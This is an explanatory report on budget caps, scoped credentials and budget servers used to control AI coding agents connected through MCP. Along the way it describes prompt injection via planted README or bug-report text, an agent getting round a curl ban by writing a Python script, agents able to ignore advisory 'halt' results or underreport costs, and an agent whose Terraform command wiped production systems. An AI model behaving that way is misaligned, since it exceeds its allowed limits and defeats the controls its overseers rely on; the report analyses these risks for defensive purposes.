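# Budget limits and least-privilege API keys as controls on AI coding agents connected through the Model Context Protocol

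## How coding agents reach tools, and where caps and credentials apply

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit code, run commands and call outside tools in a loop. Well-known examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and Windsurf. Agents connect to many outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Separate programs called MCP servers offer tools that any compatible agent can discover and call. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), downloads of the software kits for building with MCP had passed 400 million a month by July 2026.

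A coding agent spends money and acts on outside services. The model's provider bills each request by the text token, the unit (often a word or part of one) in which models read and write. The outside services require an access token, a credential that a program presents to show what it may do. An API key is a simple and usually long-lived kind of access token. Common advice to developers is to cap spending and to follow the principle of least privilege, by which a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

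### One task and its vocabulary

Suppose a developer types "fix this bug and open a pull request". The code is in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by the version-control program Git. A commit is one saved set of changes. A branch is a separate line of commits, which keeps unfinished work away from the main version. Pushing a branch copies it from the developer's machine to a shared service such as GitHub. A pull request is a proposal there to merge the branch into the main version, which colleagues can review. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds, tests or deploys code when a repository changes, often using its own secrets. A push can therefore start programs on machines that the agent never accesses directly.

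Anthropic lists writing commit messages, creating branches and opening pull requests among Claude Code's functions, so Claude Code can do the Git work in this task without further help.

### The loop, step by step

The host is the application the developer runs. It sends the model a first request containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's prompt. The model cannot run anything itself. It replies with text or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The host carries out the call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

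Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example close to this task. The model first requests a run of the test suite, and three tests fail. It then reads the source and test files. In its third reply it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth reply is plain text, and the loop ends. To open a pull request, the model would instead continue with requests for the host to commit the change, push the branch and call a tool on a GitHub MCP server.

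The call to the MCP server goes through a client, a small component inside the host that handles the connection to that server. The client sends a message with the tool's name and inputs, and the server turns it into a request to GitHub with an access token attached. GitHub checks the token and creates the pull request, and the server passes the confirmation back to the host. Under the Model Context Protocol's architecture, the server receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The protocol therefore doesn't give the server the agent's reason for making the request.

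| Step | Where money goes | Which credential applies |
|---|---|---|
| The host sends the conversation to the model | The provider bills the text tokens read and written | The key or login that pays for the model |
| The host edits files and runs tests | Nowhere directly | None, but commands can run with the developer's own access |
| Git pushes the branch | Perhaps to CI, if the push starts it | The developer's Git login |
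| The MCP server asks GitHub for a pull request | To the outside service, if it charges | The access token the server holds |
| The host sends the result to the model | The provider bills again, for the conversation plus the result | The key or login that pays for the model |

Long runs cost more than their number of steps suggests because every request carries the conversation so far (see the last row). If the first request holds *b* text tokens and each round trip adds *a*, the model reads *nb* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 text tokens over *n* requests. For example, if the first request holds 10,000 text tokens and each round trip adds 2,000, the model reads 190,000 over ten requests and 10.9 million over a hundred, about 57 times as many.

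The provider can cache its computation and reuse it when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an old one. Bolin explains that this makes the work of running the model grow linearly instead of quadratically. But if an MCP server changes its list of tools during a conversation, which it may do, the start of the request changes and the provider has to process the whole request again. Tool descriptions also make requests longer. By default, Claude Code loads MCP tool descriptions only on demand, but when that feature is off, every connected server adds all its descriptions to every request.

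### Local servers, remote servers and the shell

An MCP server can run on the developer's machine or elsewhere. In the current specification, the client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the basic text channels between programs (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). The client reaches a remote server at a web address over HTTP. In the July 2026 version of the standard, a tool call to a remote server is one self-contained web request whose headers name the operation and the tool (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A proxy between the client and the server can therefore sort or limit tool calls without reading their contents.

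Local and remote servers also receive credentials differently. In Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, the set-up command for a local server for Airtable, a database service, supplies the API key through an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another when launching it. A remote server gets an access token in a header of each request, or the user signs in through OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a password.

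An agent with a shell, the command line through which it runs tests, can reach tools without MCP. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The agent in the example could skip the MCP server and open the pull request with GitHub's command-line program, using whatever login the developer has left there. A narrow access token on the MCP server would not limit that request, because the token would never be sent to GitHub.

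Hosts do place checks on shell commands. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves commands that could change something. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. But rules that match a command's wording are easy to bypass. *Security*, a chapter in a guide to coding agents by the software company Software Mansion, gives the example of an agent that isn't allowed to call the download program curl and writes a Python script to do the same thing.

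A sandbox is firmer because the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so a local MCP server runs outside it with the user's full access. Codex has the same gap, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails there. Data can still leak with the sandbox on. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its guide that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out, and a task that ends in a GitHub pull request needs that domain.

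### Three kinds of credential

Every agent needs some form of API key to bill its model use, unless the user logs in with a subscription instead. In Claude Code, this key is often stored in an environment variable named ANTHROPIC_API_KEY. Anthropic's *Manage API key environment variables in Claude Code* describes a notice that appears when a logged-in user also has such a key active, because the key can lead to unexpected charges. Anyone who holds the key can run up a bill, but the key alone does not give access to the developer's repositories or databases.

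MCP servers hold credentials that give access to other services. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes two kinds. OAuth can supply short-term access tokens with limited scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files or writing to one repository. But not every service supports OAuth, so many servers ask the user for a long-lived API key instead, and users often put it in a configuration file. Some of those files end up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. It attributes this to popular set-up guides that tell people to put the key there. That explanation is plausible, though GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets and so has an interest in the problem.

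The agent can also find credentials on the machine that nobody gave it, such as SSH keys for logging in to servers, cloud logins, and passwords in project files, because it reads files and runs commands with the developer's permissions. Anthropic points out in its deployment guide that making the project folder read-only does not solve this, since the folder itself may contain credentials.

The kinds can overlap. A developer may pay for Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, using ordinary Amazon cloud credentials. Imperva, another security vendor, points out in *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?* that every shell command the agent starts inherits those credentials. If they also permit changes to storage or servers, the agent can use credentials meant for paying the model bill to alter the company's infrastructure. Claude Code has a setting that withholds named variables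 and files from commands, but only inside the sandbox.

One remedy is to keep the credential away from the agent. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the key to each outgoing request. Claude Code's cloud sessions handle GitHub this way. The real credential stays on Anthropic's servers, and the virtual machine holds a short-lived substitute for that session. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the proxy runs checks before attaching the real credential, such as confirming that a push goes only to the configured branch. The agent then has no long-lived credential to leak, though it can still do anything the proxy allows.

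### What a cap limits and what a scope limits

A budget cap stops the run when the total cost of its requests reaches a set figure. A credential's scope limits which actions are possible, and the service applies it to each request regardless of how many came before.

An action that costs little can therefore do serious damage. Software Mansion's chapter cites a March 2026 case in which an agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and wiped the developer Alexey Grigorev's production systems. A credential without permission to delete would have prevented this. No workable spending cap is low enough to do so, because the model needs only a few dozen text tokens to write such a command.

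In the reverse case, an agent that may only read files is asked to "improve this codebase". It reads, reconsiders and reads again without exceeding its permissions. At an assumed price of $5 per million text tokens, and without caching, the hundred requests calculated above would cost about $54 in reading alone, compared with 95 cents for ten. The software kit that runs Claude Code's loop limits neither round trips nor spending by default, but it has an option for each.

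A hard cap is enforced by software outside the model, such as the host, the provider, or a gateway (a proxy through which all model requests must pass). An advisory budget is a figure the model is told about and asked to respect. It can be lost in long runs, because hosts summarise old conversation when space runs short, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive the summary. A hard cap still applies after a summary, but it takes no account of progress. In the failing-tests example, a limit of two tool-using round trips would have stopped the agent after it had read the files and before it fixed anything.

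A cap on model requests also does not count money spent elsewhere, such as on a cloud machine that an MCP server rents at the agent's request. The July 2026 version of MCP may slightly increase this uncounted spending. It deprecates sampling, which lets a server request model output through the host, and directs server developers to the model providers instead. A server that follows this advice uses its own key, so the host's cap does not count the cost.

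### Mistakes, planted text and stolen keys

The simplest source of harm is an agent's mistake, which requires no attacker. The agent may delete the wrong thing or repeat a failing step for hours because the model misread the situation, or because a careless user gave it a vague instruction and left it unattended. A permission the agent doesn't need may go unused for months, which makes it easy to leave in place.

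Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The material could be a web page or an issue (a bug report or request filed on a repository). The model receives both the developer's instructions and the contents of files as text in one conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a README, the introductory file of a repository, with unusual instructions that Claude Code might work into its actions. In the bug-fixing task, the bug report could contain such text. An attacker will try to do the most damage the agent's credentials allow, so a permission the task doesn't need matters much more than it does with an honest mistake.

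The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. Software Mansion argues that coding agents are useful because they have all three, and that access to private data is impossible to remove from most of them. An attacker can also do harm without private data, by planting text that makes the agent do the attacker's work at the expense of whoever pays for the model.

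Someone who steals the agent's key can send requests from another machine, bypassing the host's permission prompts, its sandbox and any cap the host enforces. The provider or the outside service can still restrict those requests through the account's spending limit and the access token's scopes and expiry date.

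## Spending caps in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf

All three products can limit spending, but two have changed names. SpaceX finished buying Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). On 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build but kept the software that runs the agent's loop, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX announced no changes to prices or plans at the time, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf in 2025, as Drew reported in *Cognition Aims to Be the Switzerland of AI Agents with App Makeover*. Windsurf became Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026, and in its *Devin Desktop FAQ* Cognition promises existing customers the same plans and prices.

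| Limit | Period | Who can raise it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: budget flag | One run | Whoever starts the run | The run ends with an error |
| Claude Code: workspace limit | Month | Administrators | Spending in the workspace stops |
| Claude Code: seat allowance | Five hours and a week | Nobody directly, but owners can allow usage credits | Work stops or continues on credits |
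| Cursor: X Subscription | Month | The user, or a team's administrators | Paid extra usage pauses, included usage continues |
| Cursor: older Teams plans | Month | Any member, unless administrators restrict it | Paid usage stops for the whole team |
| Devin Desktop: quota | Day and week, or week only | Nobody directly, but users can buy credits | Work continues on credits or pauses |
| Devin Enterprise: budgets and member limits | Month | Administrators, sometimes by automatic approval | New work stops |

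### Claude Code's limits

The narrowest limit in Claude Code is --max-budget-usd, an option the user adds to the command that starts a run. With a value of 5.00, Claude Code stops once its own estimate of the cost reaches $5. The option works only in print mode, which scripts and CI jobs use to run a prompt without further input and print the result, so it can't cap spending in an interactive session.

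A run can start subagents, helper agents that work on parts of the task. Their spending counts toward the cap, according to Anthropic's *CLI reference*. Since version 2.1.217, Claude Code also blocks new subagents once spending reaches the cap and stops any still running in the background. But the count restarts whenever a script resumes an earlier conversation, so a script that resumes the same conversation twenty times with a $5 cap each time can spend $100 without triggering the cap.

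Companies that pay for API use can set a monthly spending limit with Anthropic. Their accounts are divided into workspaces, each with its own members, keys and limits. When the first developer signs in to Claude Code through a company's API account, Anthropic creates a separate workspace for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Workspaces* says this is the only workspace that supports monthly limits for individual users. Each developer gets a personal key there, which stops working if an administrator removes the developer. A workspace limit applies to every request made in the workspace, including those from runs without the flag and from anyone using a stolen key.

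Administrators can also set rate limits, which slow spending without capping the total. For a company with 200 users, Anthropic suggests 20,000 text tokens per minute for each user, or 4 million in all. The limit applies to the whole organisation, so one developer's agents can temporarily use the share of colleagues who are idle. At $5 per million tokens, using 4 million a minute would cost $1,200 an hour.

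On Team plans and some Enterprise plans, each developer instead has a seat with a usage allowance, which Anthropic doesn't measure in dollars. The allowance resets over a rolling five-hour window and a weekly one, and using the Claude chatbot also draws on it. When it runs out, the agent stops unless the company has turned on usage credits, which charge further work at API rates. Anthropic explains that owners of Team accounts can buy these credits in advance, while seat-based Enterprise customers pay afterwards. Administrators can cap credit spending for the organisation, and on many accounts also for groups or individual members. Other Enterprise plans have no allowance and charge from the first token, so only a spending limit can stop an agent there.

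On the individual Pro and Max plans, Claude Code offers to raise or remove the credit limit as soon as the user reaches it. This is convenient, but it means the user makes the decision in the middle of a task they want to finish.

Anthropic's limits don't apply when a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The cloud provider bills the company, which has to set limits in that provider's billing console or route requests through a gateway that enforces its own limits.

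### The one-cent test

One developer tested the budget flag by asking Claude Code for a 2,000-word essay on bees with a cap of $0.01. Claude Code reported that it had hit the maximum budget and returned an error code that a script could detect. It also reported a cost of $0.0844, more than eight times the cap. The model had written only 48 text tokens.

The run used Claude Opus 4.7. *Budgets*, the documentation for the self-hosted Claude Code AWS Gateway, lists prices for the previous two Opus models. Applying those prices to the reported counts gives exactly the reported cost.

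| Item | Text tokens | Price per million | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to the cache | 11,699 | $6.25 | $0.07312 | 86.6% |
| Read from the cache | 20,117 | $0.50 | $0.01006 | 11.9% |
| Output | 48 | $25.00 | $0.00120 | 1.4% |
| Other input | 6 | $5.00 | $0.00003 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 31,870 | | $0.08441 | |

Loading the context therefore caused 98.5% of the cost. The developer's prompt was about eight words long, but Claude Code sent almost 32,000 tokens with it, mostly its own standing instructions and tool descriptions. The provider had already cached some of this from earlier use, and it charged 25% more than the ordinary input price to write the rest to the cache.

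The developer found that running the same command again was much cheaper. But even with the whole context in the cache, the request would have cost about 1.7 cents, so no run with this context could have stayed within the one-cent cap.

According to the developer, Claude Code adds up the cost after each reply and only then compares it with the cap. The figures fit this, and Anthropic now warns people who use the flag, "Spend can pass the cap, so leave headroom." An exact check beforehand is impossible because the length of a reply is unknown until the model has written it, but the host can make a rough estimate from the amount of text it is about to send. In this case, even the lowest estimate would have shown that the first request was too expensive.

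### How far spending can pass a cap

Suppose the host checks the total only between requests. It sends a new request only if the recorded spending is still below the cap, *B*. At that moment some requests may be in flight, meaning that the host has sent them but hasn't yet recorded their cost. Once the total reaches *B*, the host sends nothing more, and the only further spending comes from requests already in flight. If these cost *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ, then

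final spending < *B* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ.

A single agent normally has one request in flight, so it can exceed the cap by at most the cost of that request, while ten agents working in parallel can exceed it by the cost of ten. In the one-cent test, one agent could spend at most 9.4 cents (the one-cent cap plus 8.4 cents for a request). Ten such agents starting at the same moment could have spent 84 cents before the first check.

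A more realistic case is a long run with a $5 cap, in which each request carries 200,000 text tokens of earlier conversation, adds 2,000 new ones and produces 2,000 of output. At the same prices, each request costs about 16 cents if the earlier conversation is cached. For customers who pay with an API key, the cache lasts five minutes by default. If the agent waits longer than that, perhaps for a slow test suite, the provider has to process the whole conversation again and the request costs $1.31.

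| State of the cache | Cost of one request | Bound for one agent | Bound for ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation still cached | $0.16 | $5.16 | $6.63 |
| Cache expired | $1.31 | $6.31 | $18.13 |

Single requests can be larger than this. The model in the test accepts about a million text tokens and can write up to 64,000 in one reply. A request that reached both limits would cost between $7 and $8 at these prices, so an agent that has spent just under its $5 cap could in principle end up spending more than $12.

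To keep ten agents below $20 when each request may cost $1.31, a user can work backwards from the bound and set a cap of about $6.87. This works only if one counter tracks spending across all ten agents, as it does for subagents in a single Claude Code run. Ten separate runs with a $5 cap each could together spend about $63.

### Why the estimate can differ from the bill

Claude Code calculates its dollar figures on the user's machine by multiplying token counts by Anthropic's list prices, without accounting for discounts or promotional prices. A company with a 20% discount would therefore hit a $5 cap when its actual bill was $4. At least one limit that Anthropic enforces itself works the same way. In Claude Tag, an agent that takes requests in chat threads, usage counts toward the spending limit at list price, and Anthropic applies any discount only on the invoice.

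An estimate can also be too low. Claude Code AWS Gateway stores prices in its database code, so it would undercount spending if a provider raised a price before anyone updated the code. Local figures also leave out work done on other machines. Anthropic directs API customers to their account's usage page for the authoritative amount.

### Cursor's limits

New Cursor customers now buy the X Subscription, which SpaceX introduced in October 2026. It combines Cursor with the Grok chatbot and the social network X, and its paid plans cost from $8 to $200 a month. According to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), the price includes a pool of Grok model usage. Customers pay extra for other companies' models, through top-ups charged at API list prices. Existing Cursor customers can keep their old plans.

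On the X Subscription, an individual user can set a monthly limit on paid additional usage. If they leave it blank, there is no cap. Cursor's *Spend limits* explains that the limit applies to credit the user spends, not credit they buy. Automatic top-ups therefore can't raise the limit, but they can leave the user with credit they can't use until the next month. Reaching the limit doesn't necessarily stop the agent, because the plan's included usage keeps working. An agent that can use a Grok model may keep making changes after paid usage stops.

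On the older Teams plans, any team member can change the spending limit unless an administrator has turned on a setting that prevents this. The limit also covers the team as a whole. In *Set each member's usage quota in the team version*, a thread on Cursor's forum, bpzhang complained that one person's heavy use could make the product unavailable to everyone. The reply recommended alerts for individual members, but according to Cursor's *Spend alerts*, these only send an email.

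Cursor lets enterprise customers set spending limits for individual members and groups. When several limits apply to the same person, Cursor uses the highest, so a strict limit may have no effect on a member who also has a higher one.

Cursor's own enforcement can also lag behind spending, so usage can briefly exceed a limit. On the older plans, Cursor credits the customer for the excess. But if the customer raises the limit in the same billing cycle, Cursor may charge for some or all of that excess.

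Customers on the older plans who choose no limit may get less warning than they expect. According to a reply in another forum thread, *On demand usage*, Cursor charges the customer's card during the month, with invoices starting at around $20 and rising to a maximum of around $100. If an agent spent $5,000, the customer would see about fifty or more ordinary-looking charges.

### Windsurf's limits under the Devin name

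Devin Desktop gives each paying user a quota and sells prepaid credits for work beyond it. Pro users and people with a full seat on a Teams plan have both a daily and a weekly quota, according to Cognition's *Self-serve plans*. Max users have a larger weekly quota and no daily limit. The daily quota prevents an agent that goes wrong overnight from using up the whole week's allowance, which can happen on a Max plan.

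When the quota runs out, free users have to wait for it to reset, while Cognition lets paying users continue on credits. If the credits run out too, the session pauses, so a prepaid balance acts as a hard cap. Auto-reload weakens this protection by buying more credits whenever the balance falls to a chosen level. Administrators can set a default spending limit for each session, which protects better against a single run going wrong.

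Members of a Teams plan share one balance of credits, and any member's agent can use it up. To prevent this, administrators can place members in up to three tiers with different limits. A user with an eligible ChatGPT subscription can pay for OpenAI's models through it, and that usage doesn't count against Cognition's Devin quota.

Enterprise customers have the most elaborate system, in which administrators can arrange monthly budgets in a tree. According to Cognition's *Usage policies*, usage in a lower budget also counts toward every budget above it, and work stops when any of them runs out. For example, if two departments each have a budget of 600 units under a company budget of 1,000, either can spend its full 600, but together they can't spend more than 1,000. Each member can also have a personal limit, and new work stops when the member reaches either that limit or the budget. This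 is stricter than Cursor, which applies the highest limit.

A member who reaches the personal limit can ask for more. The company can approve these requests automatically up to a ceiling and send any above it to an administrator. In that case, the ceiling is the effective limit for anyone willing to ask. Devin Review, Cognition's code-review product, counts toward the budgets but not toward personal limits.

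### Advisory task budgets

Anthropic's API also offers an advisory "task budget", introduced as a test feature with Claude Opus 4.7. The developer sets a target of at least 20,000 text tokens for the whole task, and the model sees a running countdown as it reasons, calls tools and writes. As the countdown nears zero, the model should finish its current work and report what is left to do, but nothing forces it to stop.

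An agent that follows a budget can stop more cleanly than one cut off by a hard cap. If the budget runs low while the agent is working on the thirty-first of forty files, it would finish that file and list the nine that remain.

The disadvantage is that an advisory budget depends on the model's judgement. The model can't predict how much text a tool will return, so it may start a step that exceeds the budget. If the budget is too small for the task, the model may skip parts of the work or not start. After the host summarises a long conversation, the developer's program has to pass on the remaining amount, or the model will proceed as if it had a full budget again. The budget also offers little protection from a malicious tool that gets the model to keep working.

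A task budget also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of money. At the Opus prices above, 100,000 text tokens cost 5 cents when read from the cache and $2.50 when generated as output.

Developers can combine a task budget with a hard cap, setting the budget low enough that the model usually finishes before reaching the cap. Setting a maximum length for each reply helps limit the overshoot described earlier. This is also a hard limit, so it can cut the model off mid-sentence, but at 16,000 text tokens, the output of each request in flight can cost no more than 40 cents.

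### Typical costs and how to choose a cap

Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 per developer a month. The cost stays below $30 per active day for 90% of users. Anthropic recommends starting with a small pilot group because costs vary widely with the model, codebase size and number of agents.

These figures suggest that a limit of $30 a day would interrupt about one in ten developers. A developer who spends $30 a day would spend $600 in a month with twenty active days. If the company instead set a monthly limit of $250, the top of the average range, that developer would reach it on the ninth active day.

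A monthly limit does little, however, to stop an agent from overspending in a single night. A $600 limit covers 46 average days of work, and a runaway agent could spend all of it before anyone noticed. A cap on each run is more useful. Anthropic's example command sets a $5 cap, which is more than a third of an average day's spending. An unattended task that costs more than that is unusual enough to check.

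The averages can understate the cost of agent teams, in which several Claude Code instances work together. Anthropic estimates that a team uses about seven times as many text tokens as a standard session when its members plan their work before acting. If cost rises in proportion, a day's work that would have cost $13 would cost $91.

A Claude Code session can be expensive even when the developer isn't using it, because a scheduled task sends the full conversation each time it runs. At the Opus prices above, an hourly task with 200,000 text tokens of conversation and an expired cache would cost about $30 a day.

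Pike (2026), in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, describes a small startup that spent far more than average. Pike and a co-founder had automated much of their programming, and the agents were fixing bugs and updating software with little supervision. Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI all emailed them about extra charges. They kept going, partly because the agents were producing useful work, then discovered they were spending $10,000 a week. Pike compares this with another company's advice to spend $1,000 per engineer per day, which is about 77 times Anthropic's average. The founders cut their spending sharply within a couple of days while keeping most of the speed.

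Notifications alone had not been enough. A cap would have forced the founders to look at the bill earlier, but it would have interrupted work they valued. It would also have missed part of the cost, because their cloud agents pushed unfinished work to GitHub about ten times as often as sessions run by a person, which hugely increased CI runs.

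## Budget servers that the agent calls through MCP

Claude Code's per-run cap doesn't work in interactive sessions, where a developer may leave an agent working for hours. Some developers have tried to solve this with an MCP server that the agent checks with before it spends money. *Budget Limits for Claude Code, Cursor, and Windsurf via MCP* proposes Cycles, an open-source budget service built by the paper's author, Mavashev.

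l6e is a similar product by a consultant who posts as bennettdixon. bennettdixon, in *Show HN*, describes a Cursor bill of $1,263 for one month, with tasks that looked like $2 of work costing $8. The claims for both products come from their makers, who want people to adopt them. l6e also has a paid plan at $15 a month.

### Reserve, execute, commit

With Cycles, the agent estimates what its next step will cost and calls the cycles_reserve tool with that amount. If the budget has room, the server sets that amount aside. The agent carries out the step and calls cycles_commit with the actual cost, which the server charges before returning the rest to the budget. In an example from the Cycles documentation, the agent reserves 100 units, uses 63 and gets 37 back. If the agent decides to skip the step, it releases the whole reservation.

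The Cycles server returns ALLOW if the agent can go ahead, DENY if it shouldn't, or ALLOW_WITH_CAPS if it can go ahead within constraints such as shorter replies or no expensive tools. ALLOW_WITH_CAPS can let the agent finish its work cheaply when money is short. But according to the Cycles documentation, the constraints are something the client "should respect". l6e returns only "allow" or "halt", though it also reports how much pressure the budget is under so that the agent can economise.

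Reservations expire after a set time, so a crashed agent doesn't tie up money forever. For a long step, the agent might reserve money for five minutes and renew the reservation every minute. But if the agent crashes after the provider has charged for a request and before the agent commits the cost, the reservation expires and the server returns the money to the budget even though it has already been spent.

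Retries can also make the count wrong. Each Cycles request carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated message and count it only once. The key doesn't help if the host sent the request to the model twice, because the provider may bill for both.

### Two agents sharing $10

Suppose two agents share a budget of $10, and each is about to start a step estimated to cost $6. The table compares what happens if they only read the balance with what happens if they reserve money first.

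| Event | Reading the balance | Reserving first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A checks | Sees $10 and starts | Reserves $6, leaving $4 |
| Agent B checks | Sees $10 and starts | Asks for $6 and gets a refusal |
| A finishes at a cost of $5 | $5 left | Commits $5 and returns $1, leaving $5 |
| B continues | Finishes at a cost of $6 | Reserves $5 for a smaller step |
| Total spending | $11 | At most $10 if B's estimate holds |

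Both agents read the balance correctly, but it had changed by the time they spent the money. Mavashev's *Your AI Agent Budget Check Has a Race Condition* gives a larger example of ten workers who all see the same $5. A reservation avoids this because it is atomic, meaning the server checks the balance and deducts the amount in a single operation, so no other agent can claim the same money in between.

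Reserving doesn't remove all overspending, since a step can cost more than its reservation. Suppose *k* steps are still running when the server grants its last reservation, and they exceed their reservations by *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₖ (zero for any that don't). If the server records every actual cost in full, then for a budget *B*

final spending ≤ *B* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ.

With reservations, agents can exceed the budget only by the amount they underestimate the cost of their requests. If ten agents each underestimate by 10 cents, the overshoot is at most $1. Without reservations, it could be nearly the full cost of the requests in flight.

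The errors can be much larger than 10 cents. In the earlier example of a conversation with 200,000 text tokens, a request costs 16 cents if the conversation is still cached and $1.31 if it isn't. Ten agents that each budget for one cached request could overspend by $11.50 in total if the conversation isn't cached. The length of a reply is also hard to predict. In a comment on Mavashev's article, the developer Andre Cytryn asked whether Cycles reserves too much and returns the difference, or uses a more accurate prediction.

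Cycles has three settings for a step that costs more than its reservation. Under REJECT, the default in the March 2026 documentation, the server refuses to record a cost above the reserved amount. The provider has already charged for the work by then, so the server's balance will be too high unless the agent records the cost in some other way. Another setting, ALLOW_WITH_OVERDRAFT, records the excess as a debt. According to Cycles, the server refuses new reservations once the debt passes a set limit.

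### The makers' case against provider caps

Mavashev argues that model providers' own caps usually cover an account instead of a session, apply to only one vendor and leave out the cost of tool calls. Mavashev also writes that most coding agents have no built-in way to stop at a spending limit, and bennettdixon makes the same complaint about Cursor.

The claim about sessions is partly out of date because Claude Code has a cap on scripted runs and Devin Desktop has session limits. But it still holds for interactive Claude Code sessions and for Cursor.

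Companies can cap each developer's spending through a gateway that Anthropic offers for its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains how to set the cap by day, week or month, and gives the example of $100 a day for contractors. One bad session could still use a contractor's whole $100 for the day.

*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) reports that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, so an employee who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000. A budget server that both agents consult could apply one limit to the total across vendors.

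Mavashev is also right that a provider's cap doesn't count what other services charge. Cycles can include those charges, but only if the agent or some other program reports them.

### An agent that doesn't ask

The Cycles and l6e tools normally run only when the model calls them, and neither server receives the requests that the host sends to the model. l6e receives only what the agent sends it, such as an estimate of text tokens and the name of the model. Its installation steps therefore include copying an "enforcement rule" into the project to instruct the agent to use the budget tools.

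Neither product's standard setup blocks an agent that ignores its instructions. According to the Cycles documentation, the server doesn't sit between the model and its other tools, and when it refuses a reservation, "nothing in the MCP protocol forces" the agent to stop. The same page advertises enforcement "with zero agent code changes", but without such changes, enforcement works only if the agent cooperates. l6e's "halt" is likewise only a tool result, which the model can disregard.

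Cycles rejects negative amounts and refuses reservations that exceed the budget, even if planted text caused the agent to request them. But these checks apply only to Cycles's own records, so an agent can still spend money without a reservation or report a cost lower than the real one.

In one example in the Cycles documentation, a Claude Code agent with a $5 budget reserves money before every model request. Even a cooperative agent can't do this, because the model can only call the reservation tool in a reply, which already costs money. The host then has to send another request to give the model the tool's result. An agent can't get approval for the request it is already answering, but it can reserve money for a later stage of work or for a subagent, which is how l6e uses its check.

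The checks also add to the bill. With 200,000 text tokens of cached conversation, each extra request costs at least 10 cents at the Opus prices above. Reserving and committing in separate replies adds about 20 cents to a step that would otherwise cost 16. Combining several tool calls in one reply would reduce the added cost.

l6e also has trouble knowing what the agent has spent. The provider reports exact usage to the host, but the model doesn't normally see it. Unless something supplies those counts, l6e relies on the agent's estimates. Users can import their bills to calculate a correction factor for each model, and the sample settings show a factor of 72 for one version of Claude Opus. If real factors are similar and multiply the agent's estimate, an uncorrected budget of $5 could allow $360 of spending.

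Asking the agent to budget may still save money. bennettdixon chose an MCP server over a proxy partly because it was easier to install, and partly because an agent that has to use a budget tool takes the cost of its actions into account. In bennettdixon's experience, the agent opens fewer unnecessary files and plans ahead. The post reports that l6e's whole documentation site cost $0.99 to build, but doesn't specify whether the figure came from a bill or from l6e's own estimates. It also doesn't compare this with the same work done without l6e, and bennettdixon agrees that the effect on quality needs wider testing.

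The effect is plausible, since Anthropic's advisory task budgets use the same idea. Like them, l6e could help a well-behaved agent avoid waste, but it isn't reliable when an agent is stuck in a loop or following an attacker's instructions, which is when a limit matters most.

### Making the check binding

Two developers who build their own agents reached a similar conclusion in *Why Agents SDK needs a before tool call hook*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One showed a spending check that the model would call as a tool. The other replied that the model shouldn't be responsible for enforcing its budget, and the first agreed.

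The makers of Cycles suggest putting the budget check in the code that carries out an expensive action. In their example, a bot that buys advertising can do so without calling Cycles if the developer only installs Cycles beside the advertising tool. The bot can't skip the check if the advertising tool itself rejects any purchase without a valid reservation.

Such a check can also run in the coding agent. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all support hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically at certain points, such as before a tool call. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* presents them as a way to ensure that an action happens without relying on the model to choose it. A developer could write a hook that blocks a tool call unless it finds a valid Cycles reservation.

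A simpler option is *mcp-budget*, a proxy between the host and its MCP servers that counts tool calls and blocks further calls once they reach a limit. The limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it counts a free search the same as renting an expensive machine.

All these methods control tool calls, but an agent whose calls keep failing can still run up a bill by sending the model more requests to decide what to try next. A limit on model spending therefore has to cover the model requests.

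### Gateways and keys with budgets

A gateway receives every model request before the provider does. LiteLLM, for example, holds the real provider key and issues "virtual keys" that work only through the gateway. An administrator can create a virtual key with a $5 budget for a single task and give Claude Code only that key. Once the budget runs out, the gateway refuses further requests, whether or not the limit appears in the model's context.

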